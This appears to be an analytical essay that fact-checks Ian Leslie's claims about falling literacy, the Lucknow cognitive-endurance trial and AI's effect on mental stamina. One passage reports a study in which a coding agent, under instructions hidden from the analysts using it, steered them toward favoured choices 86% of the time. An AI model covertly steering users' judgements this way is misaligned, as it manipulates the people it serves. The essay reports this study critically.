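# Ian Leslie on AI, the decline of reading and the loss of mental stamina

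## Leslie's argument and the decline of reading

Ian Leslie is a British author and journalist who writes about psychology, culture, technology and business. He first worked as a creative strategist at advertising agencies in London and New York, and now publishes a newsletter called The Ruffian. In essays there since January 2025, he has argued that sustained reading trains people to think hard for long stretches, that this ability is becoming rare, and that AI will probably weaken it further.

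The argument works as a chain. People read fewer books and long articles than they used to. That kind of reading is exercise for the mind, so those who give it up lose condition. AI then removes more of the exercise, because a person can have it summarise the book or draft the essay, and the capacity for hard thinking weakens again. Leslie put the whole chain together in *The Stamina Gap* (2026), with an analogy from physiology. Fast-twitch muscle fibres suit sprinting and tire quickly, while slow-twitch fibres suit long-distance running. Office work, he writes, is a stream of fast-twitch mental tasks, and a long novel works the slow-twitch side. (He makes an exception for people who use AI to organise serious study.)

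A few terms recur in this debate. *Deep reading* means regularly reading books and long articles with sustained attention. *Cognitive endurance*, which Leslie also calls mental stamina, is the ability to maintain mental performance throughout an effortful task. He distinguishes it from intelligence and knowledge. In a *post-literate society*, most people can read, but the written word no longer shapes culture, politics and habits of thought.

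The AI in question is mostly the *large language model* (LLM), which produces text in response to prompts and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Using an LLM to reduce the mental work of a task is a form of *cognitive offloading*, as is writing a shopping list. Offloading can leave a person without a skill in two ways. In *deskilling*, someone loses a skill they once had because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. In *failure to acquire a skill*, someone never learns it because the tool did the work during training. Leslie is describing deskilling when he writes that unexercised mental muscles atrophy. A student who has never finished a long book is an example of failure to acquire a skill.

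The first step in Leslie's argument is that people read less. This combines two claims, that people read less well and that they read less often, and the evidence for the two looks quite different.

### How well adults read

In *How - and Why - To Read* (January 2025), Leslie starts from the results of the Survey of Adult Skills. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, assessed 160,000 adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies for the survey. Leslie reports that literacy fell in nearly all countries among adults without higher education and in 13 countries among the more educated, and that 30% of Americans read at the level of a ten-year-old. He took his figures from a Financial Times column by Sarah O'Connor, which The Irish Times republished as *Are we becoming a post-literate society?* (2024).

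The second figure matches the OECD's report, *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*. The first needs a correction. O'Connor correctly identified the group whose scores fell nearly everywhere as adults with below upper secondary education, meaning people who never finished secondary school. Leslie's phrase "without higher education" describes a much bigger group, since it also includes everyone who finished school and went no further.

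Despite the slip, Leslie's looser phrase is close to true. Only 27 of the countries took part in both rounds of the survey, which were 11 years apart for most of them. Among adults over 25, scores fell for the least educated in 19 of the 25 countries with comparable figures, for those who had finished secondary school in 19 of 27, and for graduates in 13 of 27.

The 30% comes from Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, who was talking about Americans at Level 1 or below on the survey's scale. The exact share was 28%, up from 19% in 2017, according to US government statistics in Village Voice News' *Survey: Growing number of U.S. adults lack literacy skills*. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, adults at Level 1 can find information on a page but can answer only simple questions about it. The comparison with a ten-year-old is Schleicher's; the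 survey tested nobody under 16. The size of the increase calls for some caution because the OECD changed how it scores people who fail an easy opening test between rounds. The OECD expects this to have a negligible effect on national averages, but it declines to publish a trend for the least educated Americans because so many of them took only the basic tasks.

Part of the fall in scores may reflect demographic change, since populations have aged and migration has grown, and both tend to pull scores down. OECD statisticians reweighted the 2023 sample to match the earlier population by age, gender and immigrant background. The effect was mostly modest, though the falls in Austria and France were no longer statistically significant. Comparisons by education level can also mislead. If the best readers among early school-leavers now stay on and finish school, but read less well than their new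 peers, the average drops in both groups even though nobody reads any worse. The OECD warns about this kind of shift, but it can't explain a fall in the average for a whole country. Literacy fell significantly in 11 of the 27 countries, held steady in 14 and rose in two (Finland and Denmark).

Literacy has therefore declined in a large minority of countries, but the decline is recent and mostly among weak readers. The OECD compared its results with a similar survey from the 1990s and judged the long-run trend "relatively stable". Its press release, *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024), said that the top 10% had improved, which overstates the result for literacy. In the full report, scores near the top rose in six countries, fell in six and stayed flat in the other 15. In most countries, the people most likely to be Leslie's deep readers understand what they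 read roughly as well as they did a decade ago, though a comprehension test can't show whether they still read books.

### How often Americans read

The best source on the decline in reading for pleasure is the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers ask people to recount everything they did in one 24-hour period. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 236,270 of these diaries from 2003 to 2023, leaving out 2020 because the pandemic had interrupted the interviews. The share of Americans aged 15 and over who read for pleasure on an average day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. This is a relative drop of 43%, which the University of Florida's *Reading for pleasure in free fall* reports as "more than 40%". Starting from 2004, the peak year, slightly exaggerates the decline, but the trend across the whole period, about 3% a year,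 compounds to a similar drop. The study appeared in August 2025, so Leslie could not have cited it in his essays of January and May that year.

A diary of the previous day is better evidence than a question about the past year, because people forget and like to look well read. The method still has weaknesses. The survey counts magazines, newspapers and audiobooks as reading, and until 2006 it also counted scripture. It probably misses blogs and online news, so an hour spent reading a long essay on a phone may count as technology use. The response rate fell from 57.8% to 35.8%. And because each person was interviewed only once, the data can't show whether individuals gave up reading or each generation reads less than the last.

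The people who still read are a shrinking group, but they read for longer. They averaged 1 hour 37 minutes on the day in question in 2023, up from 1 hour 23 minutes in 2003. This fits Leslie's case better than the headline finding does, because it is roughly the pattern one would expect if deep concentration were becoming a luxury good, as the subtitle of his 2026 essay claims.

The strongest dissent comes from Wallace-Wells (2026), a journalist who had himself lamented the decline. In *Is this what a post-literate era looks like?*, he went back to the same time-use survey and found that older Americans account for most of the lost reading time. Other surveys show little change in book reading.

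| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read for pleasure on a given day | 28% (2004) | 16% (2023) | Bone and colleagues |
| Minutes of reading a day, everyone | 21.9 (2003) | 16.2 (2025) | Wallace-Wells |
| Minutes a day, ages 65 and over | 58.5 (2003) | 32.4 (2025) | Wallace-Wells |
| Minutes a day, ages 25 to 34 | 9.6 (2003) | 10.2 (2025) | Wallace-Wells |
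| Read a book for pleasure in the past year (National Endowment for the Arts) | 61% (1992) | 49% (2022) | Bone and colleagues |
| Read a book in any format in the past year (Pew) | 78% (2011) | 75% (2025) | Wallace-Wells |
| Average books read in a year (Gallup) | 15.3 (1990) | 14.6 (2025) | Wallace-Wells |

Some of this conflict is only apparent. Average reading time among the young can hold steady while fewer of them read, provided the remaining readers read more. The National Endowment's figure for 2022 rises from 49% to 55.6% when listening to books is included, but Leslie does not have in mind listening while doing the dishes. The Gallup average also fluctuates. *The 'Reading Crisis' in Perspective*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, puts it at 15.6 in 2016 and 12.6 in 2022, before the recovery that Wallace-Wells reports. Even so, the American evidence supports the claim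 that fewer people read on any given day much better than the claim that reading is collapsing. Leslie wrote in May 2025 that people could debate the speed of the retreat but no longer its direction. That holds for daily reading, but the direction is still open to debate for reading at least one book a year.

### Who is giving it up

In the May essay, *Seven Features Of Post-Literate Politics*, Leslie (2025) says the drop-off is steepest among the highly educated people who make up the elites. This seems to contradict the January essay, in which the widest declines were among the less educated.

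The time-use diaries, which measure the habit of reading rather than the skill, also show the steepest fall among people with the least education. By 2023 Americans with a postgraduate degree were 2.79 times as likely to read on a given day as those who had gone no further than high school, and the gap had widened over the two decades. This counts against reconciling the two claims by supposing that less educated adults are losing the skill while graduates keep it but lose the habit. Leslie gives no figure for his claim. He refers readers to articles by Sam Freedman and John Burn-Murdoch, and Burn-Murdoch's has no breakdown by education.

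Leslie's sentence could be defended as a claim about absolute losses. Bone and colleagues compare groups by ratio, which can mislead about such losses. If, hypothetically, daily reading fell from 40% to 26% among graduates and from 20% to 10% among everyone else, graduates would have lost more percentage points (14 against 10) even as their relative lead grew. Rose Horowitch, in The Atlantic's *The End of Reading Is Here*, also describes a "collapse" among college graduates. Leslie may have meant something like this, but he doesn't say so, and as it stands the best available evidence is against him.

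### Phones, feeds or something older

Leslie is more careful about causes than many who share his worry. In January he called social media "a likely culprit", after remarking that people probably blame it for too much. By May he was writing that phones can't be the explanation, because the trend is hardly new, although they seem to be speeding it up. Bone and colleagues cite earlier work that has reading for pleasure falling in America since the 1940s. In the figures Wallace-Wells gives, 3.6 of the 5.7 minutes lost since 2003 had gone by 2010, when smartphones were still fairly new. (A little of that early drop may be an artefact, since the survey moved Bible reading into another category in 2007.)

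The essayist James Marriott makes a similar argument less cautiously in *The dawn of the post-literate society*. He blames smartphones for the decline of reading, which he thinks may end liberal democracy, and he quotes Leslie's description of TikTok as "rocket fuel for populists". Marriott admits that his history is highly simplified, and he has since expanded the essay into a book, *The New Dark Ages*.

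A long decline also requires an earlier high point, and it isn't obvious there was one. If there was, it was short. Leslie himself notes that societies in which most people could read and write are only 150 to 200 years old. The McGill writer adds that mass printing of books and magazines took off only after the Second World War, at about the same time as television, and that American students' reading scores have stayed fairly level since testing began in 1969.

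Burn-Murdoch (2025), in *Have humans passed peak brain power?*, points out that maths and problem-solving have declined along with reading, and concludes that the underlying problem is a loss of focus. He blames the design of digital media, in which endless feeds and constant notifications have replaced deliberate browsing with passive consumption. He says active, intentional use of the same devices is often harmless or even good for people. This possibility is more awkward for Leslie because it would reverse the causation he proposes. People would be reading less because they can't concentrate, and getting them to read more would treat a symptom.

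The adult survey gives this only weak support. Burn-Murdoch says numeracy is falling in most countries, but the OECD found that adult numeracy rose in eight, held steady in 12 and fell in seven. Literacy did clearly worse than numeracy over the same years, which is a little easier to explain if the problem is specific to reading.

### What writing is supposed to do to the mind

Leslie's concern about the decline of reading comes largely from two older books. Neil Postman, an American cultural critic, argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that literacy made citizens better at thinking and arguing, that secular democracy depended on these skills, and that television was eroding them. In Leslie's account, prose sets out one proposition after another and leaves them on the page, so a reader can check whether the second follows from the first, whereas a speaker can use tone of voice to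 carry an audience past a gap in the logic. Writing imposes the same discipline on the writer, and Leslie says he has often discovered that he believed something else when he tried to make a thought make sense on paper.

Postman owed much to Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of literature, whose *Orality and Literacy* appeared in 1982. Ong held that writing "separates the knower from the known". In a culture without writing, knowledge is always something a particular person tells others. Written knowledge exists apart from whoever said it, so readers can ask whether a statement is true without asking whose side the speaker is on.

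In the May essay, Leslie reverses this argument. If writing made people more detached and analytical, a retreat from writing should make politics more like the oral cultures Ong described. He lists seven features, the first three of which are outside the newsletter's paywall. The first is the end of objectivity, which he sees in appeals to "lived experience" and a habit of treating every argument as a tactic. The second is a rise in mysticism, including astrology, QAnon and the religious tone of talk about AI. The third is what Ong called "heavy" characters, the outsized figures that people without writing could remember. Leslie classes Donald Trump as heavy and Barack Obama, whose admirers valued his learning and subtlety, as "light".

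Leslie offers the list as "provocation and stimulation", and it should be read that way. He has picked examples that fit, and the age of print has plenty of similar ones. Horowitch notes that America's founders used newspapers to spread lies about their rivals, and Marriott concedes that conspiracy theories flourished in print before the French Revolution. One of Leslie's pairs weakens his case. He contrasts Jordan Peterson with Malcolm Gladwell to show heavy figures displacing light ones, but both men made their names by selling enormous numbers of books.

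### Literacy without school

There is also a problem with Ong's evidence. He relied on the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who gave puzzles to peasants in Central Asia in the 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. Peasants who had learned to read worked out the answer, while those who hadn't refused to guess because they had never been there. But the literate peasants had learned to read in lessons, which also teach other things, such as how to answer an odd question from a stranger who already knows the answer. Reading itself may therefore not have taught them to reason from premises.

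Separating the effects of literacy from those of schooling requires studying people who can read but have never been to school. In *Literacy without Schooling*, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, who invented a script for their own language. Some Vai had taught themselves to read, some could not read, and some had attended Western-style schools. Over seven years, Scribner and Cole tested all three groups on reasoning and other cognitive abilities. The self-taught readers did no better than the non-readers on most of the tests. Only those who had been to school did better on what the researchers called "logical functions", according to the summary in The Wilson Quarterly's *Background Books*. Scribner and Cole complained of the "frailty of the evidence" for claims that certain cognitive skills depend on writing. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology,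 anthropologists from the 1980s on moved from treating literacy as a force with effects of its own to studying how particular communities use it.

This is evidence against the strong version of Ong's claim, that writing by itself transforms the mind, but it weakens Leslie's claim about stamina much less. Knowing a script doesn't require anyone to concentrate on something difficult for an hour, whereas school does, day after day for years. If that long practice is what builds stamina, a country could keep near-universal literacy and still lose the habit of hard thinking. Reading books would then be one way to practice, and other ways might work just as well.

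## How mental stamina is built, and who has it

Leslie's evidence that long books build stamina starts with his own reading. In *The Stamina Gap*, he says he read Vikram Seth's *A Suitable Boy*, a novel of about 1,500 pages, in early 2025 and then felt ready for *Anna Karenina* and other big novels, as if he had increased his brain's "aerobic capacity". The comparison with slow-twitch muscle describes this experience by analogy, so it can't show that novels train minds as running trains legs. One long novel might also make the next one easier for more ordinary reasons, such as enthusiasm or a newly free hour in the evening.

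He relies on a randomised trial in India for evidence that practice builds stamina. Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2022) described it in a working paper, *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2025.

### The trial in Lucknow

The researchers worked with 1,636 pupils in grades 1 to 5 at six private schools around Lucknow, in northern India. Most of the pupils came from low-income families, and most of the teaching was by rote. The researchers randomly assigned each child to one of three groups, which met during study periods one to three times a week from August to January.

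The first group solved maths problems on a tablet, which adjusted the difficulty to each child but gave no instruction. The second did mazes, tangrams (puzzles in which flat pieces fit together into a shape) and similar games, which the researchers picked because they contained no words or numbers. The control group had the usual study hall, in which a teacher writes a few problems on the board and then does her own work. Children with tablet exercises concentrated for about 20 minutes a session, compared with zero to ten minutes in the control group. Over the school year, this added up to 10 to 20 extra hours of practice.

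To measure stamina, the researchers gave children tests of 12 to 30 minutes in listening comprehension, maths and abstract reasoning. They shuffled the order of the questions, so the same question came early for some children and late for others. If children get it right less often when it comes late, they are probably tiring. Control pupils were 12% less likely to answer a question correctly in the last fifth of a test than in the first fifth. Nearly all the children reached the end, so running out of time doesn't explain the decline.

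Practice reduced the decline in accuracy by 22% in the second half of the test. In that half, pupils who had practised scored 1.3 percentage points higher than the control group, or about one more correct answer in every 76 questions. Over the whole test the gain was 0.85 points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Brown and colleagues also calculated a figure of 9% for the whole test. This is consistent with the 22% because it expresses the improvement as a share of a larger decline, which they predicted from tests taken before the trial.

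The timing of the gain is the best reason to think that the children gained stamina and not something else. Those who had practised did no better than the others at the start of a test, whereas greater confidence or better reasoning should have helped them from the first question. In one round of tests, the researchers offered toys and other prizes for high scores. Accuracy in the first tenth of the test jumped by 16 points, but scores then fell at least as fast as before, so badly wanting to do well wasn't enough to keep accuracy up.

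School grades rose too, by about 0.09 standard deviations in Hindi, English and maths. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile, which is a lot for 10 to 20 hours of mazes or sums. An American experiment that cut class sizes for a whole year raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations. In conference slides, Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2025) attribute more than two-thirds of the gain to children paying better attention in class and learning more, and the rest to less fatigue in exams. This split is rough, since it assumes that children tire in school exams just as they did in the researchers' tests. The grades are also somewhat uncertain, because some teachers may have found out which group a child was in, though they weren't supposed to know, and only two of the six schools supplied grades from before the trial.

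Leslie says the effects "persisted for months", which is probably right for stamina. The researchers tested the children again three to five months after the sessions ended. One of their two estimates put the benefit at full strength, and the other put it at about three-quarters, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. Nobody knows whether the better grades lasted, because the pandemic closed the schools before the researchers could collect another year of grades.

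### Puzzles and novels

The games worked as well as the maths (22.0% against 21.9%), although the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. Leslie reports this result without noticing the problem it creates for his argument. Earlier in the essay he lists "solve today's puzzle" among the fast-twitch tasks that leave stamina unexercised, yet the children in the games group built their stamina on puzzles. The puzzles were short, but they exercised stamina because the children did one after another for 20 minutes without a break.

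A working day full of short tasks could therefore train stamina as well, provided the tasks are hard and nobody interrupts. Brown and colleagues speculate that people in skilled jobs get more of this practice than others. Leslie's complaint about office life would be stronger if he aimed it at interruptions, the main target of Cal Newport's *Deep Work* (2016), which he cites in support. Newport, a writer on productivity, describes a digital environment in which notifications and other demands compete for attention, according to the Oman Observer's *Thinking is a luxury good*.

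Two members of the research team, Heather Schofield and Supreet Kaur, also use the muscle comparison. In Scientific American's *How to build kids' 'cognitive endurance' in an age of distraction* (2026), they write that the act of concentrating mattered more than the task. They suggest hard puzzles, a musical instrument or certain video games as possible training, but add that researchers still have to find out which methods work best. They say the effort must be deliberate. According to the working paper, many video games don't meet this condition because constant movement on the screen holds the player's attention without any effort.

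The same condition would rule out some books. A gripping thriller also holds the reader's attention without effort on their part, whereas a reader of *A Suitable Boy* has to keep track of an enormous cast. If the researchers are right about effort, an activity's difficulty matters more than whether it involves a book. This is compatible with Leslie's advice to read long, demanding novels, but it gives them no special status.

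Others do claim that reading is special. The Oman Observer article cites literacy scholar Maryanne Wolf's view that becoming an expert reader of long texts rewires the brain and sharpens concentration. The Lucknow trial can't show whether reading is special, because none of its groups read novels. Adding a fourth group with storybooks would have been the obvious way to test Leslie's claim.

The trial is also a long way from his readers in other respects. The pupils were young children who had seldom had the chance to concentrate for long, and the first 15 hours of practice may do far more for them than for an adult who already reads. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and took tests of half an hour at most, while a big novel takes weeks. (Leslie has written separately about cognitive reserve, the idea that a mentally active life helps people cope with damage to the ageing brain, which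 is a different benefit from stamina.)

The trial also didn't involve anyone using AI or losing stamina they had spent years building. Leslie needs evidence of such a loss to support his claim that unexercised mental muscles atrophy. The closest evidence comes from the follow-up tests, in which the benefit had not clearly faded several months after the sessions stopped. That is mildly encouraging, though ordinary lessons may have helped to preserve the benefit.

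### Does the training carry over?

Most surprisingly, the trial's benefits extended to tasks the children hadn't practised. Psychologists call this *far transfer* and have often failed to find it. People who train on an attention game tend to improve at the game, which has little practical value. According to Brown and colleagues, earlier attempts to train sustained attention generally either didn't look for wider benefits or didn't find them. The evidence on training working memory and abstract reasoning is mixed, with a few recent successes.

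Brown and colleagues blame the poor record on small samples, since the earlier attention studies often had only 15 to 35 people in each group. Their own trial had hundreds, and some of its results are hard to explain without transfer. Children who had practised mazes or silent maths problems also held up better on a test of how well they remembered details, such as the colour of a dolphin, from a story they heard through headphones. Neither kind of practice could have taught them to do that. They also did better on a standard laboratory test of attention, and observers who didn't know which group they were in rated them as more attentive in class. The gains on these extra measures were small, and a second laboratory task showed no significant improvement.

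Given the earlier failures, one trial in six schools is weak support for a general theory of mental fitness. The researchers registered their main outcomes before the final tests but after the trial had begun, and they didn't specify in advance exactly how they would analyse the data. The trial is good evidence that children like these can build stamina, but much weaker evidence that any hard thinking builds a general stamina in anyone.

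### Who has more of it

The "gap" in Leslie's title is between rich and poor. He takes his figures from the same research, and they need some checking.

| Comparison | Leslie | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in poor and rich countries | Those in poor countries decline three times as fast | Three times (2022 paper); accuracy falls 7% against 4% (2025 slides) |
| Indian data-entry workers | The less educated make twice as many errors by the end of the day | Their accuracy falls twice as much |
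| California voters | Less advantaged areas tire 29% faster | More advantaged areas decline 29% less quickly |
| Time spent on independent work in class | 40% less in poor countries; 10% less for poorer US pupils | The same |

The first row matters most. Its figures come from TIMSS, an international test of maths and science for fourth-graders. In the later slides, the decline in poor countries is less than twice that in rich ones, rather than three times, and even that may overstate the gap. In their chart, pupils in poor countries get a little under 40% of questions right and those in rich countries a little under 60%. A 7% fall from the lower score and a 4% fall from the higher one are both between two and three percentage points, so there is hardly any gap when the declines are measured in points. The working paper warns that such different starting scores make the declines hard to compare.

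Leslie also implies that the trial found poorer Indian children tiring faster than richer ones, but it made no such comparison because nearly all the pupils came from similar backgrounds. The evidence on rich and poor pupils comes from TIMSS and PISA, a similar test for 15-year-olds. In the United States, Black and Hispanic pupils' performance declined 72% more than white pupils' during TIMSS.

His mistake about the data-entry workers exaggerates the difference between the groups. If one group's errors rise from 100 to 110 and another's from 100 to 120, the second rise is twice as large, but the second group makes only 9% more errors. He understates the difference between voters, because if the decline is 29% slower in advantaged areas, it is about 41% faster in the rest. "Fatigue" here means that as voters move down a long ballot, they become less likely to make an active choice and more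 likely to settle for the default. The researchers had no data on voters' incomes, so they judged advantage by the racial make-up of each precinct.

These are all correlations, and poverty could affect test scores and work in many ways besides stamina. Leslie omits a finding that would have supported his argument better. In Pakistan, a birthday cut-off decides when children start school, so some have had more schooling than others of nearly the same age. Brown and colleagues compared 5,300 children on either side of the cut-off and estimated that an extra year of school made the decline in performance during a test 31% smaller. They detected no benefit in the worst quarter of schools, and the gains were concentrated where pupils spent more time working on their own. This fits Scribner and Cole's finding that, among the Vai, schooling made more difference to reasoning than literacy did.

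Leslie's subtitle calls deep concentration a luxury good, which implies that it is valuable and scarce. Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, found some evidence of its value by measuring the endurance of 15 million Brazilian exam-takers and linking it to their later wages. Leslie goes further and endorses Newport's prediction that the ability to think without distraction will gain value as it becomes rarer. These studies show that some people have less stamina than others, but none follows stamina across decades, so they leave open whether people today have less than their parents did.

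### Quiet classrooms

Leslie accuses educated elites of no longer valuing concentration. His example is Emma Smith, a Shakespeare scholar at Oxford, who he says has called the ability to concentrate a product of capitalist ideology and described distraction as a radical act of resistance. His paraphrase may be fair, but without her own words we can't tell whether she was arguing a position, describing someone else's or teasing. Even if she meant it, one professor's opinion is poor evidence about elites.

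His argument about schools is better supported. He says that many Western countries have come to see orderly classrooms as repressive, and that poorer pupils lose most from the resulting noise. He criticises Britain's Labour government for making it harder to punish or exclude disruptive children. The working paper partly supports him. It lists disruption and unruly classmates among the barriers to independent work, and reports that poorer American pupils attend schools with considerably more disruption.

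However, Leslie cuts a quotation in a way that changes its meaning. He quotes the researchers as saying that when teachers set independent work, many students "end up disrupting other students", but he leaves out that these students "cannot even attempt the problems". Half of a class may be below the level of the work, and children who can't do any of it become noisy. The researchers adjusted the difficulty for each child and let pupils put their heads down and stop whenever they liked. The trial therefore shows that poor children will concentrate when the work suits them, but it did not test whether stricter discipline would have the same effect.

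Opponents of strict discipline object that schools disproportionately exclude poor children, and that a child at home gets no practice at concentrating in class. Leslie is right about who benefits only if the gain to the poor pupils who stay outweighs the loss to those excluded, and he gives no figures for either.

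## What Leslie says AI takes away, and how he uses it

Leslie makes the third step of his argument in a single paragraph of *The Stamina Gap*. He grants that AI can help people build endurance, since it is a good way to organise a programme of study, but he thinks it is "probably detrimental" for the median user. If mental labour makes someone a better thinker, he reasons, then a labour-saving technology must have hidden drawbacks. His examples are getting AI to summarise a book, turn a paper into bullet points, draft an essay, or design a system architecture (the overall plan of a piece of software). In each case, he says, the slow-twitch muscles atrophy because they get no exercise.

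The essay cites no study of people using AI. Leslie infers the harm from the muscle comparison and the Lucknow trial. That inference holds only if people would otherwise have done the mental work themselves, and if they don't fill the time saved with something equally demanding. Someone who asks for a summary of a book they were never going to read hasn't missed any mental exercise. A programmer who hands over routine coding and spends the afternoon working out why the system keeps failing may think harder than before. The children in Lucknow gained as much from mazes as from sums, so it shouldn't matter much which hard task people do, as long as they still do one.

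Leslie's phrase is "median user/usage", but the typical request could be harmless while the typical user is still worse off. A person might make dozens of requests a week for flight times and synonyms without harming their stamina, and then lose several hours of practice by asking for one finished essay.

In January 2025 Leslie suspected that the capacity fades "fairly quickly" when people give up deep reading. A year later he stated the atrophy as fact, although he was still relying on the same research.

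### Drafting as thinking

In *How Not To Use AI*, published a week after *The Stamina Gap*, Leslie (2026) advised readers not to let AI write for them. He gives several reasons, only one of them about the mind. He says most people on LinkedIn want to come across as interesting thinkers, and obvious AI prose undermines that impression. He also says readers dislike signs of artificiality in writing much as they dislike overfilled lips, though he accepts that they may get over it. AI's stylistic habits have also already become clichés. Leslie thinks any cliché marks the absence of the writer's mind, and he calls one that obviously came from an AI "a kind of double absence".

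Leslie gives a reason for not drafting with AI that bears on his larger argument: "the drafting of a thought is the thinking of it". He resents this and wishes it weren't true. He says that even if a writer puts all their ideas into a detailed prompt, the result will be emptier than a draft written from scratch. Editing doesn't fix this for him, because the generated draft sits there "blotting out my own words".

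This is a believable report from someone who writes for a living, and it fits his earlier remark that he often discovers what he believes by trying to write it down. But it explains only why a particular piece comes out worse, or less his own, not why the writer would be less able to think next month. That would happen only if the writer handed over drafts often enough to fall out of practice, and Leslie offers no evidence about how often would be enough.

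People also think by talking. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* gives the example of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who worked out many of their ideas on long walks together. If the benefit comes from putting half-formed reasoning into words, talking with a suitable AI might preserve it. But much depends on who does the talking, because a chatbot will expand a vague line into four confident-sounding paragraphs, whereas on a walk the speaker would have to finish the thought themselves.

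In *Pitfalls of AI journalism* (2026), Leslie describes how the habit might grow. Pangram Labs, a company whose software estimates whether an AI wrote a text, had analysed six years of articles by a national newspaper's sports reporter. If the analysis is right, the reporter began 2026 by using AI to finish pieces, then to draft them, and relied on it heavily for most of his dispatches from the Winter Olympics. Leslie says the story may not be accurate, and he dislikes the public shaming that followed. Even an accurate analysis would show only that the reporter had stopped drafting at the busiest time of his year, not whether he had become any worse at it.

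### Whose idea was it?

Leslie returned to the subject in October 2026, after the provost of Dartmouth College, Santiago Schnell, resigned over his use of AI. Pangram's software had classed all nine articles Schnell published that year as overwhelmingly AI-written. Schnell said AI had only assisted him and that the intellectual judgement was his own. In *Why I Don’t Believe In Centaurs*, Leslie (2026) rejects this defence, which he hears constantly from people caught posting AI prose. (A "centaur" is a human and an AI working as a team.) He now extends his warning from drafting to brainstorming. He writes that people who use AI heavily at either stage may feel that they did the thinking, but they are deceiving themselves.

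He says he believes this intuitively, and he cites one study in support, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked 50 professional analysts to carry out a realistic statistical analysis with its coding agent. As Requarth (2026) explains in *Feels like thinking*, the analysts had to recommend whether to continue a hypothetical farming programme. They faced four choices with more than one defensible answer, such as whether to measure productivity by crop yield per acre or per dollar spent. The researchers had instructed the agent to favour a particular option each time, without telling the analysts. The agent could argue for its option but could not hide data or misrepresent results.

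The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Without its influence, they should have chosen that option about half the time. The researchers assigned the favoured options at random, so the agent's preference must have caused the difference. If the choices it didn't influence split evenly, the agent determined roughly seven in ten of all the choices.

This is good evidence for Leslie's point about ownership. The analysts made the final decision, but it depended heavily on an instruction they couldn't see. Requarth notes that the task was data analysis rather than writing, but argues that the result should apply to any intellectual work involving expert judgement. That is reasonable, though an op-ed writer usually starts with a view to defend and may be harder to steer than an analyst choosing between two respectable measures. A persuasive human colleague might also have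 had a similar effect. The study is nearly irrelevant to the claim about stamina, because it measured how far people went along with an AI on one task and didn't test whether they thought less well afterwards.

### The *Iliad*, one summary at a time

Leslie is a keen user of AI. In *How I Use ChatGPT* (January 2025), he lists more than 40 things he had recently asked ChatGPT or, more often, Claude to do, and tells readers they are probably not using AI enough. Most of the requests are harmless, such as asking whether Jerusalem artichokes could go into an oxtail stew or which handkerchief to wear with a navy suit.

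Some of his other requests look very much like the ones he would warn against a year later. He asked for a summary of the argument of a 5,000-word essay, along with the counter-arguments, and for the goals, methods and findings of a scientific paper. It's unclear from the list whether he then read either one. The summaries may have left him more time for long books if he used them to decide what to read carefully, but if he read only the summaries, he missed the mental exercise of reading the originals.

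Leslie is stricter about using AI for writing than for reading. He doesn't ask for a draft in any of the requests. He had AI check his newsletter for errors and suggest how to make a piece 30% shorter, and in October 2026 he was still using it for proofreading and research. This fits his rule about drafting, but his advice about summaries needs an exception that *The Stamina Gap* doesn't state.

The *Iliad* suggests what the exception might be. As he started each book from Book 2 onward, Leslie asked AI for its major plot points. (The poem's 24 "books" are more like long chapters.) Knowing the plot in advance spoils little, because Homer's opening lines announce Achilles' anger and the deaths it will cause. Alexander Pope's eighteenth-century translation included a prose summary before every book. Much of Book 2 is a catalogue of Greek ships and their commanders, and a modern reader who gets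 lost there may never reach Book 3, so for that reader a summary leads to more hard reading.

The AI summaries of the *Iliad* would have replaced the reading if Leslie had gone straight from the summary of Book 2 to the summary of Book 3. A reader can also lose the exercise less obviously, by reading every page but relying on the AI to keep track of what is going on. Leslie values novels because they make readers attend to details "while keeping a whole world in your head". By that standard, another of his requests is more of a problem than the *Iliad* summaries. On page 623 of *A Suitable Boy* he met a character called Netaji, couldn't remember who he was, and asked the AI. Keeping track of Netaji is part of the exercise he recommends. One lapse in 600 pages matters very little, but a reader who asked at every chapter would be leaving much of that work to the AI.

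Other people accept different uses of AI. *How To Use AI for the Ancient Art of Close Reading* (2026), an article from the AI teaching group fast.ai, recommends pausing after a paragraph to question an LLM. Its sample questions include what a term means, which saves the reader from looking it up in a dictionary, and how the paragraph connects to what came before. A reader who always asks the second question leaves the hardest part of following an argument to the LLM.

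At the other extreme, Warner (2026), in *Let's Try to Not Become Huge Dopes*, ridicules Nicholas Johnston, the publisher of Axios, for using LLMs to keep track of plots and characters, explain themes and make sense of old prose in books such as *The Last of the Mohicans*. Warner says Johnston is deliberately eroding his ability to read. Johnston uses AI in some of the same ways as Leslie, but delegates more of the interpretation to it. Warner has no evidence of erosion, and Johnston says he "plowed through" his summer list, which many people don't manage without AI. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), in which developers who used AI understood less of their work, except when they asked it for explanations instead of delegating to it.

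### Who gains most from AI

Leslie also has a more cheerful argument for people who already read a lot. In January 2025 he asked whether deep readers are backward-looking economic losers, and answered that their skills may become more valuable because scarcity often raises prices. But scarcity raises prices only if demand holds up. Few people can now do long division quickly by hand, and nobody pays them extra for it, because calculators also removed the demand for the skill. The same could happen to anyone whose main skill is digesting long documents.

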